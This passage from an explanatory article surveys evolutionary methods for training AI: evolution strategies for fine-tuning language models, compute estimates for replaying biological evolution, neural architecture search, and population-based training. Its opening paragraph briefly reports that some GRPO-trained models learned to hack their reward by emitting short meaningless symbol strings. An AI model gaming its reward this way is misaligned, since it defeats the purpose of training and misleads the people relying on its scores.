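The methods may also differ in their side effects. The replication found that ES led to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. However, when Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, ES changed its general behaviour less than GRPO did at a similar level of reward. In some GRPO runs, but no ES runs, the model also learned to hack the reward, raising its score with short strings of meaningless symbols. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ES gives broader reasoning coverage than GRPO, which means that the model can solve more problems if it gets many attempts, even if its first attempt is no better.

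### Why so few copies can be enough

If all seven billion weights of the largest Qwen model mattered equally, 30 copies would give noise about 15,000 times as strong as the signal. ES worked, so the effective number of weights must be far smaller. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning has low intrinsic dimension, meaning that it can succeed by moving the weights along a small number of directions, though each may involve billions of weights. They did not test this hypothesis.

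Salimans and colleagues give an example in which the number of weights is a misleading measure of a problem's difficulty. If a program feeds every input to a network twice, the network has twice as many weights to adjust, but the problem is no harder, and with suitable settings ES behaves exactly as before. If fine-tuning a model for Countdown effectively had 1,000 dimensions, the noise from 30 copies would be about six times the signal, and a few hundred generations would average most of it away.

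The remaining weights still drift at random, because ES perturbs them too and has no way to exclude irrelevant weights. This drift wouldn't affect the score on Countdown, but it might damage abilities that Countdown doesn't test, which could account for the forgetting.

Thirty scores also provide little new information. A full ranking of 30 copies holds at most 108 bits, so a thousand generations would supply only about 13 kilobytes. Selection on this scale must mostly bring out abilities that gradient descent had already put into the weights. ES's success in fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that it could have produced the model.

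### Scores without a gradient

Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and many useful scores don't. A small change to a weight usually leaves a whole-number network unchanged, while a slightly larger one makes the output jump, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. ES needs only the score from running the network. For example, the 2026 paper *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* applies the EGGROLL approach to networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to train a model directly on whether at least one of several answers is correct, and to train a trading agent directly on its profits. ES could also train a language model together with a calculator, a database or other software that backpropagation can't pass through.

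A developer has good reason to choose ES for these problems, and so would a self-improving AI. ES also suits long tasks with one score at the end, especially as AI agents take on work that lasts for hours. But each copy still has to run through the whole task, so delayed rewards make every generation slow, though they don't add noise.

### The cost of repeating biological evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence from nothing, so one could try to repeat the process on computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computation that would take. They count about 10¹⁹ insects in the world and, erring on the high side, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Allowing ten times as many neurons for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment. A simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second,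 and a very detailed one up to ten billion. Models that simulate groups of neurons together could need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second to replay a billion years of this in one year. But their inputs give a lower end of about 10³⁴ per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ calculations over the year.

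Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. One of Cotra's six methods, the evolution anchor, equates the computation needed to train such an AI with all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) explains that the total of 10⁴¹ calculations comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by an average population of 10²¹ animals and by 10,000 calculations per second for each animal, about as many as a nematode worm performs. Cotra treated the total as a soft upper bound, assuming that human designs and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of only 10% in the forecast. When announcing the draft,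 Cotra also warned that the numbers were still in flux.

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Simulating the environment the animals lived in could take very little additional computation or a great deal. Ahuja and Schmidt collect revised figures that run from 2 × 10⁴⁰, their own upper bound based on the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, to 10⁶⁰ for a simulation of the whole planet down to its molecules. Both original estimates also assume that Earth was not exceptionally lucky. If intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets like ours, a single replay of evolution would probably not produce it.

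Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the largest training run with a public estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is about 100 trillion times larger. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, but even a run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would be about 10 trillion times too small. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a training run would reach Cotra's figure in about 22 years, if the supply of chips and electricity could keep pace for that long.

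The comparison overstates the advantage of gradient descent, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains and culture evolution had already produced. A developer could also run evolution far more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to thinking, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these numbers. Applied to Cotra's figure, a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would mean that evolving intelligence from nothing takes far less computation than training GPT-6 Astra, while a reduction of 5 would mean it takes about a billion times more.

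## Evolving the architecture: neural architecture search

Engineers have traditionally chosen a network's architecture by reasoning and experiment, and neural architecture search automates that work. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide it into three parts:

- The search space is the set of architectures that the program can produce. Whole networks offer too many choices, so most programs design a small module, called a cell, and stack copies of it in a pattern that people chose.
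- The search method decides which architecture to try next. It may evolve architectures, pick them at random, or use reinforcement learning to train a second network that proposes them.
- The evaluation method estimates how good each architecture is.

Evaluating candidate architectures takes most of the computing time. According to Li and Talwalkar, training one in full on a standard image task takes four hours on one GPU. Stopping the poor candidates early reduces the average to 19 minutes. Weight sharing, in which all the candidates take their weights from one large network, reduces it to less than a minute but makes the estimates of their performance much less reliable.

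### Regularized evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved networks that classify images. They borrowed their search space from NASNet, an earlier project that used reinforcement learning. The program designs two cells, one that keeps the image's resolution and one that reduces it. Each cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation from a fixed list to each, and adds the outcomes. People set everything else, including the number of cells and their width.

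The search starts with 100 random architectures, which the program trains and scores. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
2. Copy the architecture of the most accurate one and make a random change, such as replacing one operation or connecting a step to a different earlier result.
3. Train the child from scratch and measure its accuracy on 5,000 pictures kept out of its training.
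4. Add the child to the population and drop the oldest member.

Earlier programs of this kind dropped the worst member of the sample. Real and colleagues suspected that this rewarded luck, because the same architecture can score differently each time it is trained. A lucky network could survive for the whole search and fill the population with its offspring. If the oldest network is dropped instead, an architecture can last only through descendants that score well in their own training runs. In the breeder's equation, luck in training lowers heritability, and dropping the oldest stops one lucky score from counting repeatedly. It also worked better than dropping the worst in an artificial test where noisy scores were the only difficulty.

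Real and colleagues ran five evolutionary searches, five with reinforcement learning and five at random, all in the same search space and with the same training code. Each search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in about half the time that reinforcement learning took. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, although the evolved networks needed less computation to run. Both did better than random search.

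The researchers then enlarged their best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Source of the cell design | Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | People | 56 million | 80.4% |
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 80 million | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 89 million | 82.7% |
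| PNASNet-5 | Search guided by predicted accuracy | 86 million | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 87 million | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged further | Evolution | 469 million | 83.9% |

At a similar size, AmoebaNet-A beat the best human design in this comparison by 1.3 percentage points. Human designers had needed more than a year to gain 1.1 points, from Inception-ResNet V2 in 2016 to Dual-Path-Net in 2017. By that measure, the one-week search made faster progress than human designers.

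However, the comparison leaves out a strong human design, Squeeze-and-Excite-Net, because its published score came from a different version of ImageNet. The three automated searches used different methods but scored within 0.2 points of each other, which suggests that the search space mattered more than evolution did. People designed that space, drawing on years of experience with image networks.

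People also improved on what evolution found. One person extended the evolutionary process by hand and adjusted the resulting network for speed. That network, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition for the lowest training cost on ImageNet.

### How much the search contributes

Random search is a useful baseline for any more sophisticated method, but many early studies used a weak version of it. Li and Talwalkar found that one study compared its method with a single random architecture, and another with only 8 on one task and 24 on the other. Real and colleagues used 20,000 random architectures but trained each in full, which wastes time on bad candidates.

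Li and Talwalkar tested a stronger form of random search, which trained many random architectures for one pass through the data, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 passes. This process has selection but no inheritance, because the surviving architectures are trained further and aren't used to produce new ones.

On a language task, this program tried more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days and reached a perplexity of 56.4. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) ENAS, a leading method based on reinforcement learning, had a published perplexity of 56.3. DARTS, which blends the possible operations and adjusts the blend by gradient descent, had reached 55.7. Li and Talwalkar combined random search with weight sharing and got 55.5, the best result for any automated search on this task, but a second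 run with different random numbers got 56.5. A network designed by people had already reached 54.4.

The results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Random search with weight sharing had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. An evolved network from a different search space, AmoebaNet-B, did better than both at 2.55%. Finding it took 3,150 GPU-days, over 300 times as many as the random search. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods. They could not have reproduced any of them exactly, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or an account of how the final network was tuned.

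In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with an even weaker baseline, architectures drawn at random without any search. For each method on each of five image datasets, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained both groups in the same way. In 13 of the 40 pairings of method and dataset, the searched architectures were less accurate on average than the random ones. NSGA-Net, which uses a genetic algorithm, beat the random architectures on four datasets but lost to them on CIFAR-10.

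The way a network was trained affected its accuracy far more than searching for an architecture did. On CIFAR-10, a full set of training tricks, such as hiding part of each picture and training for longer, added more than three percentage points to the accuracy of random architectures. The largest gain from searching was 0.69 points. With all the tricks, the best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the record.

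Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the most widely used search space, DARTS. Their accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and even the worst reached 96.18%. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the more accurate architecture changed in about a quarter of the possible pairs.

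These figures explain why selection had so little effect. By the breeder's equation, selection improves a population only if its variants differ and their copies inherit the differences. The change in ranking between the two trainings corresponds to a heritability of roughly 0.7. If a breeder copied the best of 25 random architectures from this space, the copies would be about 0.3 points better than average. The designers of the space had already removed most of the bad options, and with them most of the variation selection could use.

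One response was to reduce the computation needed for fair tests. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which calls evaluation "(Now) Surprisingly Easy" in reply to Yang and colleagues, collects benchmarks that supply ready-made scores. Some are tables of scores for architectures that researchers have already trained, and others use a model to predict the score. A researcher can simulate a search on an ordinary processor and repeat it many times, which makes it much easier to tell whether a result was due to luck. These benchmarks compare search methods only within a given space, so they can't show whether the best method would beat an engineer who is free to use architectures outside it.

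### The Evolved Transformer

Language models are a harder test for architecture search because the human design it has to beat is so good. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models have built on it since. The transformer alternates between attention layers, which update each fragment of text using information from other fragments, and feed-forward layers, which process each fragment separately.

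*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched a space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ architectures, designed to include the transformer so that it could be put in the first population. Fitness was a model's skill at predicting German translations of English sentences. Because fully training a transformer on this task took ten hours on one of Google's TPU chips, the program trained each child only briefly at first. Only children that scored above the population's average were trained further, and those that passed a second hurdle got still more training. This saves a lot of computation but may discard designs that start slowly and finish well.

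The winning design set a record BLEU score of 29.8 for English–German translation, based on overlap with human translations. It also matched the quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000, on 200 TPU chips. It also presents a gradient-descent search, similar to DARTS, that cost about $1,250. The design this search found did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

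Other researchers did not find the same advantage. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes in one code base, on models with about 220 million weights. The table compares the Evolved Transformer with the plain transformer and with one to which people made a single small change, using a different activation function called GeGLU. An activation function is the simple curve a network applies to each number inside a layer.

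| Measure | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | Transformer with GeGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 | 1.792 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.7 | 73.7 | 76.0 |
| Summarising (XSum) | 17.8 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| Answering questions (WebQuestions) | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.9 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 26.62 | 26.58 | 26.87 |

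The Evolved Transformer had no advantage even at English–German translation, the task it had evolved for. It did better than the plain transformer at understanding and answering questions, much worse at summarising, and worse than the GeGLU version on every measure.

The test may have been somewhat unfair to the Evolved Transformer, because Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, and the Evolved Transformer had worked best with its own schedule for lowering the learning rate. They argue that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on careful tuning. Most of the human designs they tested failed too, so the result shows that an architecture's published advantage often disappears when someone else implements it, not that evolution is worse than people at improving transformers.

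### Primer

Two years after the Evolved Transformer, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) answered the objection that the success of architecture search comes mostly from the choice of search space. Its search program evolved architectures from basic operations such as adding, taking logarithms and multiplying matrices. The program had no ready-made attention layer, but it could build one from these operations.

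Random search is hopeless in a space this open. Of random programs as long as the transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, whereas the worst random architecture in the DARTS space was still 96% accurate. Evolution made no progress unless the first population consisted of copies of the transformer, so the search still depended on human knowledge, but now for its starting point instead of the limits of the space.

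The program gave each model a fixed amount of training time and scored how well it predicted text. A change that slowed each training step could therefore still raise the score if the model needed far fewer steps. The search stopped weak candidates early, which let it test about 25,000 models at an average of 1.1 chip-hours each, or about 27,500 in total.

Two of Primer's changes accounted for most of the gain. The transformer's feed-forward layers used an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Primer squares the result. It also gives each attention layer a small calculation that mixes information from neighbouring fragments of text.

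The evolved program also contained many changes that didn't help. It multiplied some numbers by −1.12 to no effect, and it shared weights between two parts of the attention layer, which generally made the model worse. To find out which changes were useful, So and colleagues had to test them one by one. They recommended a version with only the two that helped.

At about 500 million weights, Primer matched Google's original T5 transformer with 4.2 times less computation, but it still needed half the computation of a transformer that already included several later improvements. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the computation to match a transformer similar to a small version of GPT-3. Training that transformer took about 72,000 chip-hours, so Primer would have saved about 48,000, on newer chips than the search used. A single training run could therefore have recovered the cost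 of the search, excluding the researchers' salaries and any earlier failed searches.

So and colleagues warned that they had tested only models far smaller than the leading ones of the time. They also found that Primer did no better than the improved transformer in an encoder-decoder model, which reads a whole passage before writing an answer.

Narang and colleagues published before Primer appeared, so Primer's main independent test came much later. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a modern transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions of it, all on the same text with the same settings. Squaring ReLU raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.3% to 48.8%, a gain more than twice the standard deviation between repeated trainings of the unmodified model. With 19 modifications, however, at least one could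 easily do that well by luck, and the gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for this.

This is weaker than a two- to fourfold saving, but the two results aren't directly comparable. A small gain in accuracy can be equivalent to a large saving in computation, and Zhao and colleagues tested only one of Primer's two main changes. Human designers again had the same trouble, as only two of the 19 modifications were clearly better than the standard design, and one of those broke down during training when the researchers moved to models with three billion weights.

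### Language models as architects

The searches described so far made changes at random or chose them from a short list. A language model can instead make informed proposals and write the code for a new architecture. This removes the need for a fixed search space, which was one of the main ways people steered the search.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes a system of this kind called ASI-Arch. A language model in the role of researcher proposes an architecture, using a library of existing knowledge and the results of earlier experiments, and writes the code. The system then trains and tests the network and records the result for later rounds. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 105 designs that the paper calls state of the art.

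That label covers only linear attention, a family of methods that replace the transformer's attention layers and use less compute. People invented the family, and its best members may still be worse than ordinary attention. The experiments were also very small, averaging about 11 GPU-hours each, whereas Zhao and colleagues needed about 128 chip-hours to train each of their 1.2-billion-weight models.

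Small experiments make it hard to distinguish a good design from a lucky one. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures even when the models have 1.3 billion weights and train on 100 billion fragments of text. Testing many designs makes the problem worse. If all 1,773 designs were as good as the standard one, and luck affected their scores as much as it affected Zhao and colleagues' standard model, the best 105 would still appear to beat the standard by about 0.4 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the gain from squaring ReLU. ASI-Arch's tests may be more or less noisy than this, but its best designs need repeated training at larger sizes before they count as discoveries.

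As a partial safeguard, Genesys, the system in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), defines a design's fitness as its average performance over several tasks and model sizes, so a design that does well on only one task or at one size gets less credit. Genesys produced 1,062 new architectures that passed its checks, and many were competitive with human designs. That is impressive for an automated process, but a search that only matches human designs gives engineers nothing better than what they already have.

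Both systems come closer to self-improvement than regularized evolution does, because they use a language model to propose designs for language models. For the model to improve itself, developers would have to build a full-sized model with one of the new designs and use it to run the next search. Experiments lasting 11 GPU-hours can't show whether that new model would propose better architectures than its predecessor.

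### Where leading architectures come from

The biggest recent change to the transformer has been the hybrid model, which replaces most of its attention layers with layers that need less compute. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post, gives two examples. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which keep a memory of fixed size however long the text is. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one full attention layer for every three linear ones. Engineers can choose such a ratio by training a handful of models, so they would gain little from a large population of variants.

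*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a hybrid model with 120 billion weights, shows how engineers can design an architecture without a search. Some of the model's layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. NVIDIA's engineers considered three quantities: the width of the data that each expert receives (d), the expert's internal width (m), and the number of experts in use at once (K). The time to read an expert's weights grows with d × m, and the time to send data between chips grows with d × K. Quality depends on K × m. Reducing d therefore shortens both times without lowering quality, as long as d stays large enough for the task.

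The engineers reduced d from 4,096 to 1,024 and used what this saved to add more experts. They knew why a model is slow, so they needed only a few multiplications to work out which variant to try. An evolutionary search might have found the same design, but only by training many models.

Search has had more success with small models that must run on particular hardware. Liquid AI, for example, used an automated search to choose the layout of LFM2, a family of hybrid models for phones and laptops that it released in 2025. People have trouble predicting how fast a model will run on a phone, but a program can easily measure the speed directly.

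There is no public evidence that any leading language model got its overall architecture from an automated search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their best models are built, so outsiders can't rule it out.

However, language models do use some individual parts that automated searches have found. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to training Nemotron 3 Super, lists squared ReLU as the activation function in the expert layers, which Primer's search had found useful in transformers. Many other language models, including Meta's Llama series, use an activation function called SwiGLU, which is built on a curve named Swish. Google researchers found Swish in 2017 with an automated search that used reinforcement learning. People had already proposed the same curve under another name, but it attracted little attention until the search found it.

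## Evolving the training settings: population-based training

Engineers usually tune hyperparameters by training a network, looking at the result and trying again with different settings. Ten attempts in a row take ten times as long as one. They can also launch many runs at once with random settings, which takes no longer than a single run but spends most of the machines on settings that turn out badly. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that combines the two. Population-based training (PBT) trains many networks side by side and regularly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Each member of the population repeats five steps:

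1. **Step.** The member trains its weights by gradient descent, using its own settings.
2. **Evaluate.** The program gives the member a fitness score. This can be any measure the developers care about, even one that gradient descent can't use.
3. **Exploit.** After a set amount of training, a member with a poor score copies the weights and settings of a better one. In one version, members in the bottom fifth copy from the top fifth.
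4. **Explore.** The member changes the settings it has copied, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. **Continue.** Training resumes from the copied weights.

This is Lamarckian inheritance, because the copy receives everything its parent has learned. PBT doesn't have to train every child from scratch, as Real and colleagues' architecture search did, so the whole search takes about as long by the clock as training one network. But as Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Population Based Augmentation*, the total computation equals that of one training run multiplied by the size of the population.

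That can still be a bargain compared with a search that has to start over. Ho and colleagues used PBT to decide how to distort training pictures, by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network would learn to cope with variety. An earlier automated method, AutoAugment, had trained 15,000 networks to find a good recipe, at a cost of about 5,000 GPU-hours. PBT trained 16 networks once, in five GPU-hours, and the resulting error on CIFAR-10 was 1.46%, compared with AutoAugment's 1.48%. (The two projects used different chips, so the thousandfold saving is approximate.)

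PBT changes the settings during training, so it produces a schedule for each setting instead of one fixed value. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models PBT mathematically as continuous learning interrupted by jumps, in which a network copies the weights and settings of a fitter one.

### A toy example

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a problem that has only two weights, θ₀ and θ₁, which both start at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²). It starts at −0.42 and reaches its maximum of 1.2 when both weights are zero. The training program can read this score but doesn't know the formula, so gradient descent has to work on a substitute:

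substitute score = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

The settings h₀ and h₁ determine how much each weight counts. One member has the settings [1, 0], so gradient descent shrinks only its first weight. The other member has [0, 1], so the reverse happens. If they train separately, each ends with one weight at zero and the other still at 0.9, for a true score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

Now suppose the weaker member copies the stronger one's weights every four steps, and each step shrinks a weight by 10%. After four steps, the first member has weights of 0.59 and 0.9, the second has 0.9 and 0.59, and their scores are tied. If the second copies the first's weights and keeps its own settings, four more steps bring it to 0.59 and 0.59. It now has the benefit of both members' training, and its score of 0.50 is higher than either could ever reach alone.

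| Steps | Best score, training separately | Best score, with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| In the long run | 0.39 | 1.20 |

Copying works here because the two members' settings differ. If the second member had also copied the first's settings, both would have kept shrinking the same weight. In the original example, the weaker member also changes its settings slightly at random, but most of the improvement comes from copying.

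On harder tasks, PBT needed both to copy weights and to copy and change settings. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 20 agents to find a goal in a maze and remember where it was. Random search scored 82, copying only the weights scored 74, copying and changing only the settings scored 82, and doing both scored 96.

### The first results

The original experiments covered games, translation and image generation.

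| Task | Members | Comparison | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional tasks | 40 | Random search | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, four games | 80 | Random search | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, six small games | 30 | Random search | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | Heavily tuned settings | 22.30 | 22.65 |
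| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | Best of several hand-designed schedules | 6.45 | 6.89 |

(The Inception score rates how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are.)

The three game results compare PBT with random search, so they provide little evidence about whether it tunes settings better than an engineer. The translation result is more relevant because the baseline settings came from extensive hand tuning and automated search. PBT improved on them by only 0.35 points, but in the time of one training run it found much the same learning-rate schedule as people had, with a low start, a thousandfold jump and a gradual decline.

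These gains depended on having a large population. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a population of ten scored about 5,500 with PBT and 5,600 without it. A population of 80 scored about 9,000 with PBT and 6,500 without it.

PBT also beat hand-tuning by engineers in a commercial test. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes how Waymo and DeepMind used PBT to train a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The network had to find over 99% of the pedestrians while raising as few false alarms as possible. The PBT version raised 24% fewer false alarms than its hand-tuned equivalent. A schedule that PBT had found also took half the training time and resources to produce a better network than Waymo's previous one.

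This is a company's account of its own project, and it leaves out how much effort went into the hand-tuned network. To use PBT, the engineers also had to build a realistic test for choosing the winners, and they spread the testing over hundreds of machines because PBT required scores every 15 minutes.

### Cutting the learning rate too soon

Human tuning beat PBT in the clearest comparison between them, an experiment on ImageNet. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used PBT to choose the learning rate for a standard image network. For each method, they ran populations of 50 and took the learning-rate schedule that produced the best score. They then trained a new network with that schedule and measured its accuracy on images not used in the search.

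| Source of the learning-rate schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PBT | 71.7% |
| Corrected method (FIRE PBT) | 76.5% |
| People | 76.6% |

Plain PBT failed because it lowered the learning rate almost from the start. A high learning rate makes gradient descent take large steps, so the network can try widely different weights but can't settle on the best ones nearby. Lowering the rate lets it settle, which raises accuracy immediately, but the steps may then be too small to reach much better weights further away. The human schedule kept the rate high until the 30th pass through the training images.

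Every 2,400 steps, or about once every two passes through the training data, the bottom quarter of the population copied members of the top quarter. PBT is greedy, in that it selects for current performance. A member that followed the human schedule would have had to survive some 15 rounds of selection against rivals that had already lowered their learning rates and scored better as a result.

Dalibard and Jaderberg corrected this with FIRE PBT, which changes what some members are selected for. It divides the population into groups. The first group competes on current accuracy, as before, and soon settles on low learning rates. Members of the second group are judged on their potential, which a separate worker called an evaluator measures. The evaluator copies a member's weights, trains the copy with the first group's low learning rate, and records how fast it improves. A network that has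 kept its learning rate high may survive despite poor current accuracy, because it may improve quickly in this test. If the evaluator's copy overtakes the best network in the first group, the copy's weights replace that network's. Further groups can be added, each judged by how well its networks do under the settings of the group before it.

The corrected method only matched people, and it needed 50 times the computation of a single run. A fair comparison would also count the runs engineers made to find their schedule, which nobody added up. But people also devised the correction. Dalibard and Jaderberg noticed why PBT was failing and built in the assumption that if two networks perform equally well with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

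### Later variants

The same weakness appears when researchers train simulated robots for longer than usual. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared PBT with random search, using 32 agents for each. On a two-legged walking task, PBT scored 3,822 points after 50 million steps of experience, and random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005 and a single agent with default settings 4,261. At that point, PBT was behind random search on four of the five tasks.

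Doulazmi and colleagues identify the early cut in the learning rate as one cause and a loss of diversity as the other, since repeated copying fills the population with near relatives. Jaderberg and colleagues had seen this loss in 2017, when all the final members in each family tree they drew descended from a single initial member.

The remedy is to divide the agents into four groups that select at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. The groups exchange agents, but a slower group copies only a faster group's weights, not its settings, which protects it from learning rates that have fallen too soon. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task and led on all five tasks after a billion steps. Part of the gain came from luck, because copying weights let other agents inherit a good way of moving that one had found by chance. On some tasks, this copying raised scores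 even when every agent kept the same settings throughout.

Bayesian versions of PBT try to make the changes to the settings less random by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to predict which settings will help most. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found that these versions tend to be greedier than the others, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They also showed that the mathematical guarantees for the Bayesian versions were weaker than earlier work had claimed. With enough time, the results of these versions approach those of the greediest schedule, which may not be the best one, since better predictions can't correct for selecting on the wrong time scale.

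Someone has to choose the interval between selections, and the best choice depends on the task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) automates this choice. The program starts with short intervals, and when progress stalls it restarts with intervals twice as long, keeping some of what the networks have learned. On eight tasks, with a budget of eight full training runs, it did better on average than five earlier variants of population-based training with untuned intervals. When the researchers picked the best of four intervals for each task for the earlier variants, one Bayesian variant did slightly better than the new program, but the difference was not significant. The new program still has settings that its designers chose, such as when to restart and how much of the old weights to keep.

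PBT has been most popular in reinforcement learning, where the best settings shift as an agent improves. Developers used it in training agents that reached human level in Quake III's Capture the Flag and grandmaster level in StarCraft II. These projects also relied on new network designs and on agents playing against one another, so they don't show how much PBT contributed.

### Large language models

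Researchers were late to apply PBT to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, in November 2026. They trained Qwen models with four billion weights by reinforcement learning, on tasks that a program can grade. Their version copies weights less readily than the original PBT because scores for language models are noisy. A member in the bottom quarter changes its settings if it trails the best member by a moderate amount, and copies a stronger member's weights only if the gap is large. When it copies weights, it also takes each setting from either itself or the stronger member with equal chance.

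Xu and colleagues compared eight members trained this way with eight separate runs that used the same computing time. In the table, "best" means the member that did best on the tasks used for selection, and all scores come from held-out tests.

| Tasks and starting settings | Best, separate runs | Best, PBT | Average, separate runs | Average, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, hand-tuned | 78.0% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
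| Logic puzzles, poor | 45.9% | 76.7% | 40.9% | 76.4% |
| Mathematics, science and code, hand-tuned | 56.8% | 62.0% | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| Using apps, normal, hand-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 77.0% | 84.7% |
| Using apps, hard, hand-tuned | 68.4% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 63.2% |

PBT had the higher average in every comparison. But a developer who needs one good model can discard the other seven, so the best model matters more. PBT barely improved the best model on the puzzles, where the hand tuning was particularly careful. On the hard app tasks, its best model did worse than the best from the separate runs.

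PBT's strongest result is in the second row. The researchers deliberately chose settings that looked plausible but made ordinary training deteriorate. PBT recovered about 96% of the difference between these settings and the hand-tuned ones in a single 66-hour run, whereas hand tuning had taken several trial runs, one after another. It helped that the researchers allowed PBT larger and more frequent changes in this experiment than in the others.

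Variety alone could explain some of the gains on the mixture of mathematics, science and code. When Xu and colleagues gave the members slightly different settings at the start and then did not intervene, the best reached 60.0%. PBT reached 62.0% in one experiment and 60.1% when they repeated it. Selection made a much bigger difference to the average, which was only 45.9% without it. On the normal app tasks, selection also improved the best model by 14 points.

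The eight members used 2,112 GPU-hours in total, which is affordable for a small model at this stage of training. Making a leading model's main training run eight times as expensive would be much harder to justify.

### What people still decide

PBT can change only the settings that people give it, within the ranges they allow. In the puzzle experiment, it could choose any learning rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³ and switch between two reinforcement learning methods, but it couldn't invent a third. It could also make some kinds of puzzle more common in training, but it couldn't write new puzzles or detect faulty ones.

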